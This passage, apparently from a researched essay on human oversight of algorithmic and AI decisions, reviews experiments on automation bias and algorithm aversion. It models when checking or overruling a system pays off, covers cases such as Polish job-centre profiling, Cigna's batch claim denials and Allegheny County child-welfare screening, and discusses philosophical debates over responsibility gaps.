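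|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: average rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: average rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians changed the evidence they saw by following the labels. In the first experiment, they treated an average of about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only three untreated. Because this group received the drug more often, about 19 would have recovered, compared with 14 in the other group, so the AI's prediction would have seemed correct. A physician could have detected the error by comparing only the treated patients in each group.

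That excuse does not hold for the useless drug, because about 21 of the 30 patients in each group would have recovered whatever the physician did. On average, the physicians left 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, and about 13 of them would have recovered without the drug. Yet the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for this group at 47.

These results may not be specific to AI. Vinas and colleagues had no comparison group that saw labels from a human colleague, and none that saw no labels. They had previously found the same pattern among members of the public who were not told that the classification came from an AI. In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI did not predict how closely they followed the labels. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and the researchers accept that deferring to a classification can be sensible in that position. The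 ratings are harder to defend, because the physicians gave them after watching 60 patients. The experiments can't show how often the labels changed a physician's judgment, because every physician saw the label before deciding.

### People who discount the machine

Other researchers have found that people reject advice that would have helped them. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, popularized the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to take advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person. In the paper's experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it afterwards, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

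Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people. One likely reason for the difference is that these participants had not seen the algorithm fail. But professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. Expertise can therefore lead people to reject good advice as well as bad. In the pathology experiment, too, the more experienced participants relied less on the AI whether or not it was right.

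*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for automation bias and for selective adherence, a tendency to follow advice more often when it matches stereotypes about a group. People did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than an identical one from a human expert in any of the experiments. In the second, with 904 participants, people showed selective adherence whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. If officials behaved this way, their review of an algorithm's decisions would remove some errors and leave the discriminatory ones in place.

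The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and did not find selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' use of an algorithm had contributed to discrimination, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. That is plausible, but the evidence for selective adherence still comes from people other than the officials of most concern. Their finding on automation bias is also narrow, because they tested only whether people defer more to a machine than to a human expert. A clerk who accepts wrong advice from either without checking would show no difference between the two, but would still show automation bias in the sense of neglecting other available information.

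Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made the same kind of comparison with 1,339 Greek teachers and got mixed results. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise, a list showing which of the five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI. The proposed mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own marks.

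When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.59 points if they thought it came from an AI. The raw difference is 0.20 points, but the researchers' headline figure of a 22 per cent larger gap comes from their regression estimate of 0.30 points. When the proposed mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference.

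Most of the error in the harsh version therefore had nothing to do with AI. Teachers left a gap of well over a point even when they were correcting a colleague and the answers were already marked. Some may have had their own views on what the exercise was worth. The AI label made the gap somewhat larger, but only when the error hurt the pupil.

Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of this extra gap to teachers' beliefs about the algorithm's ability and responsibility. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because teachers were asked about their beliefs only after they had given the mark, and on average they rated the algorithm well below the human colleague in both versions. Like Skitka's students, they deferred to a system they did not rate very highly.

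How much people know about AI may also matter. Horowitz and Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting, with help from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the pattern may not hold for military analysts, but it suggests that a short introduction to AI could move some people from distrusting it to trusting it too much.

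### How one person can rely too much and too little

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Compared with the better of the two, combinations tended to do worse on decision-making tasks and better on tasks that involved creating something. Combinations also tended to beat both partners when the people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI when the AI was better, possibly because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to accept help with it. The meta-analysis compares only overall performance, so it cannot show whether the losses came from following bad advice or rejecting good advice.

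Whether a combination of doctor and AI counts as a success depends on the alternative. Hospitals often compare AI assistance with their existing practice, and in some trials it has done much better. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under the standard practice of two radiologists reading each scan. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. In a colonoscopy trial, doctors found potentially precancerous growths in 54.8 per cent of patients with AI and 40.4 per cent without it. Neither result shows how many correct judgments doctors abandoned because of the AI, but any such harm was evidently smaller than the benefit. Sánchez notes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes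 from single studies or ones with limited designs.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how over-reliance and under-reliance can occur together. In it, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's probability estimate and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate than 78 per cent of the participants when measured against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

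When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, the average distance between their own estimates and the AI's fell by 18 per cent. Their accuracy did not improve on average. It rose when the AI was confident that disease was absent and fell when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Seeing the patient's history improved their accuracy by about 4 per cent, so the radiologists had access to useful information that the AI lacked.

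Agarwal and colleagues traced this pattern to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, an error the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the AI's assessment as an independent second opinion, although it was based on the same X-ray.

The mistakes can interact, as in this invented case. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts this patient's chance at 40 per cent. The AI estimates 30 per cent. If that estimate rests mainly on the same shadow, it adds little, and she should stay near 40 per cent or come down slightly. But if she treats it as independent, it looks like new evidence of disease because it is well above the 10 per cent average.

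In odds, 10 per cent is 1 to 9 and 30 per cent is 3 to 7, about 3.9 times higher. Multiplying her own odds of 2 to 3 by 3.9 would raise her estimate to 72 per cent. If she gives the AI about a quarter of full weight, the factor becomes 3.9 to the power of 0.26, or about 1.4. Her estimate then rises to 49 per cent, which is still a move in the wrong direction even though she gave the AI too little weight.

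Now suppose the AI's estimate is 2 per cent. The same reasoning lowers her estimate from 40 per cent to only about 30, whereas an independent estimate at full weight would have lowered it to 11. An observer would conclude that she ignores AI after seeing only this case, or that it misleads her after seeing only the first.

People can also under-rely on AI without distrusting it. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked untrained participants to judge whether statements were true, and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability. When the AI was confident, participants did worse than if they had simply followed it. They gave its estimates roughly the right weight, but were too sure of their own information. In an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring said that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it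 put the chance that a statement was true at 95 per cent. Telling these participants that the AI was reliable would probably have done little good, since they already believed it and needed instead to learn how often they themselves were wrong.

The fact-checkers used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. The researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026, even the best division of work between people and the AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. As a system improves, a larger share of its disagreements with people are the person's mistakes, so overriding it lowers accuracy on balance. This is less true for radiologists who have a patient's history, because they may disagree with the AI based on information it didn't have.

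## What it costs to check or overrule the machine

Checking an automated system takes time, and overruling it can get a person into trouble if the system was right. People may therefore accept wrong outputs even when they know exactly how reliable the system is, and in that case teaching them about its limits may change very little.

### When a check is worth making

A check is worth making if it saves more, on average, than it costs. The average saving depends on how often the system is wrong, how often a check reveals the error and how much an undetected error costs. Checking therefore pays when:

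(1 − reliability) × chance of catching an error × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose a bank's scoring system gets 2 per cent of loan applications wrong, and a clerk who opens the payslips catches 60 per cent of those errors. Each error costs the bank €5,000, and each check takes €20 worth of effort. Each check therefore saves the bank an average of €60 (0.02 × 0.6 × €5,000), three times its cost.

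The clerk may gain less from a check than the bank does. If she bears only 1 per cent of the loss, perhaps through a smaller bonus, a check saves her an average of €0.60. If she also has to make up the lost time to meet a target, she bears the €20 of effort herself and won't check. She would have to bear a third of the loss for checking to be worthwhile. The bank could instead give her time for checks, so that she has almost no lost time to make up.

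Checking doesn't always pay for the bank either. It loses money if the system's error rate falls below about 0.67 per cent, or if the clerk checks so hastily that she catches fewer than 20 per cent of the errors. The formula also leaves out the errors that the clerk may introduce. If she wrongly changes just 1 per cent of the correct results, and each mistake also costs €5,000, she adds an average loss of €49 per application. That reduces the saving from €60 to €11, which is less than the check costs, so the bank would do better to leave the scores alone.

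A clerk who knows where errors are likely can check less. Suppose the system marks half of its results as doubtful, and 3.8 per cent of those are wrong, compared with 0.2 per cent of the rest. A check then saves an average of €114 on a doubtful result and €6 on any other, so she should check only the doubtful half. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI tools for regulated firms, found that reviewers had to check all the output of a tool that gave no sign of its confidence. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, they could safely skip about half. The study also warns against estimating this workload with hindsight, since someone who already knows which outputs are wrong will underestimate it by a factor of about 2.7.

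### Whether skipping the check is a bias

It may seem unfair to call the clerk biased if she is making a sensible choice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about people who review code from AI agents, which are generative AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. When the consequences of missing a defect feel remote, "shallow review becomes the rational response", even for a reviewer who means to be careful. It also cites research in which people engaged more with checking when it was easier or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious, as the calculation predicts.

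This objection is right that a course on automation bias won't change the clerk's behaviour if she already knows the error rate and has little to lose. But although skipping a check is sensible for her, the bank loses an average of €40 each time she does it. She also fits the definition of automation bias, because she follows the output instead of checking it herself. The definition doesn't require her to act against her own interests.

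People can also reason correctly from a false belief. A clerk who thinks the system is wrong only 0.5 per cent of the time would value a check at €15 and skip it, even if she had to bear the whole loss herself. If she rarely checks, she is unlikely to discover that the true rate is four times as high. The formula omits the value of what she would learn about the system by checking. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm an AI agent's steps, suggests that this benefit will matter more as agents improve and checks catch fewer errors.

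The effort of checking also can't explain why people accept an output when the evidence against it is already in front of them. The Greek teachers who left a pupil's mark too low had a list showing which answers were correct. Some people in this position misjudge the evidence, and others may judge it correctly but find it too much trouble to disagree.

### When a correction takes extra work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which people corrected an AI less often when corrections took more effort. In the experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure that the researchers had chosen but attributed to an AI, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. Half of the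 workers also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

The workers who had to type in the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures, both wrong and right. They judged 68 per cent of the figures correctly, compared with 66 per cent for the other workers, and this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and attitudes to AI. The extra effort did not make these workers less accurate, although the researchers emphasise in the abstract the wrong figures they accepted. Having to find a better figure may have discouraged some workers from making corrections and shown others that their suspicions were mistaken.

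The balance might be different in ordinary work. The researchers measured accuracy on seven tables, and the AI's figure was wrong on four of them. If a system is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, people have far more correct outputs that they could wrongly change, so a requirement that prevents mistaken corrections could easily do more good than harm.

The workers caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits, about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category, and only 31 per cent of errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to recognise. In the bank's example, a check would save €82 if the clerk caught errors at the highest of these rates, but only €31 at the lowest. An organisation that tests its reviewers with obvious mistakes could therefore greatly overestimate what their checks are worth.

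Beck and colleagues also offered half of the workers a £0.75 bonus if they finished among the most accurate 10 per cent, but it had no meaningful effect. This is weak evidence against the idea that people weigh effort against reward, because the bonus was worth an average of 7.5 pence to each worker, on top of a fee of £1.95. The workers also had no way of knowing whether another minute of checking would win it. A larger or more certain reward might have worked.

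Workers with favourable attitudes to AI missed more of its errors. The researchers measured attitudes for only 1,230 of the workers, and these attitudes may have been correlated with other differences among them. Still, the result is consistent with the calculation, because someone who expects fewer errors has less reason to look for them.

### Following a machine that is probably wrong

An official who has checked an output and doubts it still has to decide whether to overrule it. Suppose a wrong override would bring her four units of blame, wrongly following the machine would bring one, and a correct decision would bring none. Let *p* be the probability, in her judgment, that the machine is wrong. If she follows it, her expected blame is *p*. If she overrides it, she gets four units of blame if the machine was right, so her expected blame is 4(1 − *p*). Overriding is safer for her when:

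4(1 − *p*) < *p*
4 < 5*p*
*p* > 0.8

An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore override the machine only when she is more than 80 per cent sure that it is wrong. If she wanted to be right as often as possible, she would override it whenever she was more than 50 per cent sure. When she is between 50 and 80 per cent sure, she follows a machine that she thinks is probably wrong. Suppose she has ten cases in which she is 70 per cent sure of an error. If she follows the machine every time, she can expect seven wrong decisions and seven units of blame, compared with three wrong decisions but 12 units of blame if she overrides it every time.

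More generally, if a wrong override brings *k* times as much blame as wrongly following the machine, the threshold is *k*/(*k* + 1). This imbalance can arise even when nobody intends to treat overrides more harshly. If managers blame staff equally for every mistake they discover, but discover all the wrong overrides and only a quarter of the cases where someone wrongly followed the machine, the official faces four times as much blame, on average, for a wrong override.

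An override may also burden her even when it turns out to be right, for example if she has to write a justification. If the paperwork is as unwelcome to her as half a unit of blame, the threshold rises from 80 to 90 per cent. If it is as unwelcome as a full unit, she will never override, however sure she is. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) analyses both kinds of burden. In its main model, departing from a recommendation brings an extra burden only if it leads to an error, while in another version every departure does.

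A threshold of 80 per cent is reasonable if a wrong override does four times as much harm as wrongly following the machine. The problem arises when the blame for a mistake is out of proportion to the harm it does.

### How mock jurors judged radiologists

Researchers have tried to measure this blame in medical malpractice. In an experiment published in NEJM AI, Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented cases against radiologists. In one, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Most of the results for this case come from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), and the exact figure in the last row comes from Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026).

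| What the jurors learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and the jurors learned how often its all-clear results were wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but jurors judged it more harshly when the AI had found the bleed. In the second case, a missed lung cancer, 78.7 per cent of jurors sided against the radiologist when the AI had detected the cancer. Bettelheim reports that fewer did so when they had information about the AI's error rate. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise tend to assume AI is always right.

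Jurors in the first case were about 1.5 times as likely to side against a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with the AI as against one who had wrongly agreed with it. With that ratio, the threshold for overruling the AI would be about 59 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in the official's example. But the ratio comes from comparing two cases in which the radiologist missed a bleed. If the AI flags a scan on which a radiologist sees no bleed, overruling it could mean missing a bleed, while following it would probably lead to nothing worse than an unnecessary scan. If missing a bleed would bring her 20 times as much trouble as ordering an unnecessary scan, she would overrule the AI only when she was more than 95 per cent sure that there was no bleed.

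Even before AI, radiologists had good reason to be cautious about bleeds, since a missed bleed is much worse for the patient than an extra scan. AI may make them more cautious than the patient's interests require. Bernstein worries that they will order more follow-up tests, which cost money and make patients anxious. Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association has called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products harm patients.

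Bernstein and colleagues later found that reading the scan twice could reduce the blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, in which 282 mock jurors read about the same missed bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI's result, and found no bleed either time. Nearly 75 per cent of jurors thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53 per cent for the one who read it twice. The second reading removed most of the extra blame for disagreeing with AI, but it takes time, so a radiologist has to choose between spending longer on each flagged scan and running a greater legal risk.

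These experiments measure how people judge a mistake, not how likely a doctor is to be sued. The head of The Doctors Company, a large American malpractice insurer, has seen almost no lawsuits related to AI so far, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). He also warns that agreeing with the machine can get doctors into legal trouble when its advice departs from standard care. In an earlier experiment reported by HealthExec, mock jurors considered a doctor less liable for following standard care, and also for following the AI's advice. A doctor who rejects unusual AI advice and provides standard care therefore loses only the second of these protections.

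### Workplaces where staff rarely disagreed

In 2014, Polish job centres began using a computer program to sort unemployed people into three groups. It placed about a third of them in the group with the least "employment potential", which shut them out of most training and support. Counsellors could change the result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, although 49.3 per cent of counsellors had done so at least once. Counsellors had an average of 234 unemployed people each, so that rate amounts to between one and two changes per caseload.

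Counsellors had to type a justification to change a result but not to accept one. The ministry could inspect these justifications, and the software displayed a warning that it registered all changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that counsellors mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail and also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

The counsellors had little time. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions the counsellor had to answer in the software. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took no more than four minutes. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same program, concluded that policy, organisation, professional factors and technology all affected how well staff could oversee it. Inattention therefore does not fully explain their failure to intervene.

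Counsellors could sometimes get a different result without a recorded override, so the 0.58 per cent figure doesn't show how often they disagreed with the program. One way was to choose which answers to enter. The list of obstacles to work did not include homelessness, for example, so one counsellor would choose "too much competition" or "lack of job-seeking skills" instead. Another way was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest group regardless of the automatic score. A low override rate may therefore mean that staff are avoiding the official procedure rather than agreeing with the machine.

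The labour ministry had promoted the program as an objective way to allocate support. Its guidance let counsellors change a result if a person's attitude seemed inconsistent with their answers. The ministry refused to publish the scoring rules until a court ruled against it in 2016. According to AlgorithmWatch, 44 per cent of local job centres told the government that profiling was useless in their daily work, and the national audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The government decided to abolish the program after the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have decided what data it could use.

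Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna spent much less time on each case, according to an investigation by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong for ProPublica in 2023. An algorithm looked for treatments that Cigna did not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches, according to former employees cited in Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023). The doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. That is about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims.

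Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say that doctors rejected claims without examining them. The 1.2-second figure is an average, so it doesn't show how long a doctor spent on any particular claim. But nobody can read a patient's file in that time, so if the figure is right, the doctors cannot have read the files in most of these cases.

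A check that short costs an insurer almost nothing, but it catches almost no errors. Cigna may also have had little financial reason to give its doctors more time. The claims were typically for a few hundred dollars each, and former employees said the company knew that many patients would pay rather than appeal. A wrong denial saves the insurer money when the patient pays.

The most serious allegations of hasty review concern military targeting. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. According to the report, the officers did this even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per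 cent of cases. Confirming someone's sex would not reveal that the system had mistaken a male civilian for a militant.

The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said its information systems were tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements. The army and the officers disagree about both what the system did and how carefully people reviewed its output. If the officers' account is accurate, this is an extreme case of the clerk's problem, because the people who could be killed by a mistake had no say in how long anyone spent checking.

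### Screeners who did overrule the machine

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, disagreed with their system much more often. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. From August 2016 a program gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. It marked some of the highest-risk reports as "mandatory" for investigation, but a worker could still decide against investigating those if a supervisor approved.

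A technical fault then caused the program to calculate some scores incorrectly. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers chose to investigate 66 per cent of all reports marked as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those marked by mistake. They overrode the other 43 per cent of the mistaken labels, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

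The screeners were also good at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent on for investigation almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 per cent of the others. Of the reports sent on, social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated ones and only 15 per cent of the others. The screeners had evidently found real signs of risk that the displayed score did not reflect.

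The workers took some account of the program. After the county introduced it, they investigated 71 per cent of the reports that qualified as mandatory, up from 58 per cent of those that would have qualified before. They were less successful at spotting scores that were too high, except among the highest-risk reports. Many of the errors were small, so a mistaken "mandatory" label might have made little difference to the right decision. Even a correct score is only the program's estimate, and may not be the best guide to whether a child is in danger.

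The effort of checking the program and the risk of blame for overruling it help explain why these workers behaved so differently from the Polish counsellors. They could still listen to the caller and consult the county's records, which held the correct information even when the program had misread it. This made errors easier to find and to prove to a supervisor. A supervisor's agreement may have reduced the blame for a wrong override, although De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test this. Following the program also had a downside, because the county had only enough staff to investigate a limited number of reports.

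Experience probably helped too. The workers had learned to assess reports before the program existed, so they knew how to reach a decision without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people hired later, who had always worked with a score, would catch as many mistakes.

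## How responsibility gets lost

When a screener in Allegheny County overrode the program, a supervisor had to agree, so two people could later explain the decision. In most large agencies, many more people are involved in a decision. Those who wrote the rule, built the software and sent the letter may never have met, and each knows only part of what happened. A claimant may then find nobody who will take responsibility for a mistake, even if everyone did their job honestly.

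### One refusal and five true defences

Suppose a country pays a heating allowance to anyone whose "regular monthly income" is below €1,400. A cleaner who earns €1,300 a month applies at the end of March. Her employer paid her February wages late, so her payroll record shows nothing for February and €2,600 for March. The agency's software uses payroll records to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely each claimant is to be over the limit. It recommends refusal at 70 or above. It gives her 78, and a clerk confirms the refusal. Australia's Robodebt scheme also made errors about when people had earned their money.

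| | What they can truthfully say | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The legislator | "We wrote a fair rule and gave everyone a right of appeal." | The law doesn't say how to treat wages that arrive late |
| The agency that bought the system | "It made fewer mistakes in our trial than caseworkers did, and a clerk confirms every refusal." | The agency never gave the clerk access to the payroll records |
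| The developer who set the threshold | "The contract let us pay at most 1 claim in 100 wrongly. We chose the highest threshold that achieved this, so we refused as few people as we could." | In testing, the software also refused 3 in 100 people who qualified |
| The supplier of the data | "She did receive €2,600 in March." | The supplier knew that its records give the date of payment, not the month of work |
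| The clerk | "I saw a score of 78 and had no way to find out why." | The clerk had confirmed hundreds of such scores without telling anyone that they were impossible to check |

All five defences are true, but the cleaner still has no allowance, and each of these people could have made the refusal less likely. Responsibility doesn't have to add up to 100 per cent, and giving each of them a fifth of the blame would make the mistake seem minor for everybody. If two nurses each fail to check the same dose, the other's failure doesn't make either of them less careless.

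The cleaner needs an explanation and her money, and the next person with late wages needs different software. The clerk she talks to can't provide any of these. The developer could change the software but doesn't know she exists.

### Many hands and hidden choices

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this kind of problem in 1996. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) lists the four barriers to accountability she identified: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and software ownership without liability. The five defences are an example of many hands. Bugs become a barrier when developers treat errors as inevitable, so nobody asks who should have caught a particular one. Clerks blame the computer when they tell a claimant that "the system" refused her. Ownership without liability means that a company keeps the right to sell its program but accepts no responsibility for harm the program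 causes.

Only the last of these is mainly a matter of law, and Nissenbaum proposed a legal remedy. The philosopher Trystan Goetze explains in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, that Nissenbaum wanted developers to be strictly liable for their products, as makers of hazardous materials can be. They would have to pay for harm even if they had done nothing wrong, so the cleaner would not have to prove that the developer was careless. This would help her less if a court decided that a vague law was really at fault, and even if she were paid, she might not get an explanation.

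Nissenbaum's barriers explain why responsibility is hard to find, but not who gained the power that caseworkers lost. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, studied where that power went in the Dutch student grant system. Officials there once knew many applicants and had great freedom in deciding what to give them. They might award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

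The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, and each step it automated forced it to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided alone, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected.

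Bovens and Zouridis argue that this moved discretion to the people who turned the law into software, because they had to decide what its vague terms meant. In the student grants system, designers chose one way of treating travel expenses, which an administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading of the law affects every similar case, not just the files one caseworker handles. In the cleaner's case, whoever decided that the latest month's pay was a good guide to "regular" income made policy, perhaps without noticing.

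The old officials were easy to identify but could still be arbitrary, so having a person to blame doesn't guarantee fair treatment. Bovens and Zouridis cite research showing that the legal quality of decisions rose sharply when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred when the system covered only part of the decision and civil servants relied on it too heavily. They suggest that an office where staff work through a screen may be worse than either a traditional office or a fully automated one. If so, adding a clerk to confirm the cleaner's refusal could have made the decision worse while making it look safer. Their remedies include publishing the decision trees and letting citizens point out circumstances that the software ignores.

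### Whether there is a responsibility gap

The Dutch software followed fixed rules, so its designers could always find out why it had refused someone. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that machines that learn are different. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manual defines who has control. An operator who follows it accepts responsibility for what the machine normally does, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else.

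A machine that keeps learning after it is sold has no fixed normal behaviour for a manual to describe. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The operator never told the lift to do that, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it. Because the lift learns by trial and error, the manufacturer can't remove all its errors without stopping it from learning. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be blamed for what the lift did, and he thinks it unrealistic to give up such machines.

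Another of Matthias's examples weakens his argument. The makers of a program for diagnosing lung cancer had made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, though this meant more false alarms. They knew it would frighten some healthy patients, though not which ones, and they preferred this to missed cancers. Matthias thinks they chose correctly. He also holds that knowing a machine's error rate is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question", because it doesn't prevent any particular error. But the makers can still explain why they accepted that error rate, just as the developer in the cleaner's case can explain why the software refuses 3 in 100 eligible people. Matthias also allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. The responsibility gap may therefore cover a single unpredictable error, but not the decision to accept errors of that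 kind.

Königs makes a related objection in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), arguing that a theory of responsibility gaps should not imply that ordinary technology creates them too. A brewery may know that a few of its bottles will burst without knowing which ones, and nobody concludes that the injuries create a responsibility gap. Those who believe in gaps need to explain how learning machines differ. Königs also doubts that a gap would matter as much as critics fear, since an insurance scheme can compensate victims without finding anyone at fault. Compensation would be enough for an executive who lost money by missing a meeting, but perhaps not for a claimant who wants to know why an agency judged her ineligible.

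Tigard goes further in *There is no techno-responsibility gap* (2021). He points out that holding someone responsible can mean several things, including judging their character, asking for their reasons and imposing a penalty, and that one may be appropriate even when another isn't. Perhaps nobody in the cleaner's case deserves anger, for example, but the agency still owes her its reasons. This is a convincing argument about what people owe one another, but it won't help her if the agency ignores her letters.

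Goetze, on the Blog of the APA, accepts that there may be no one to blame and asks who should put things right. Parents can't fully control or predict what their children do, but we still expect them to apologise for the damage and help repair it. Goetze thinks the makers and users of a computer system have a similar duty because the system is a product of their professional work. They should explain its decisions, correct its mistakes, and replace it if they can't explain how it decides. This approach gives the cleaner most of what she needs before anyone settles who was at fault. But five parties can each wait for another to volunteer, so somebody still has to assign the duty.

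Danaher, by contrast, argues in *Tragic choices and the virtue of techno-responsibility gaps* (2022) that some gaps are welcome. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. Any choice leaves a serious moral claim unmet, and the doctor who makes it may suffer for years. She could ask a colleague to choose, but then the colleague would bear the burden. Danaher suggests that a machine could relieve them both, if we accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result.

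This argument doesn't excuse the refusal of the heating allowance, which was a mistake because the cleaner met the conditions. It would be more relevant if the agency had money for only half of the eligible households. Even then, someone would have to decide whether the machine should favour children or the sick, so the designers would be making the tragic choice in advance. Using the machine may spare the doctor at the bedside from making that choice, which has some value, but the patients' families could still ask who wrote the priorities.

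### When the nearest person takes the blame

Matthias worried about harms for which nobody is to blame. Elish noticed that in practice people often do find someone to blame, usually whoever was closest to the machine. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, and this protects the technology's reputation.

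One of her cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators, thinking there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. It emerged afterwards that managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

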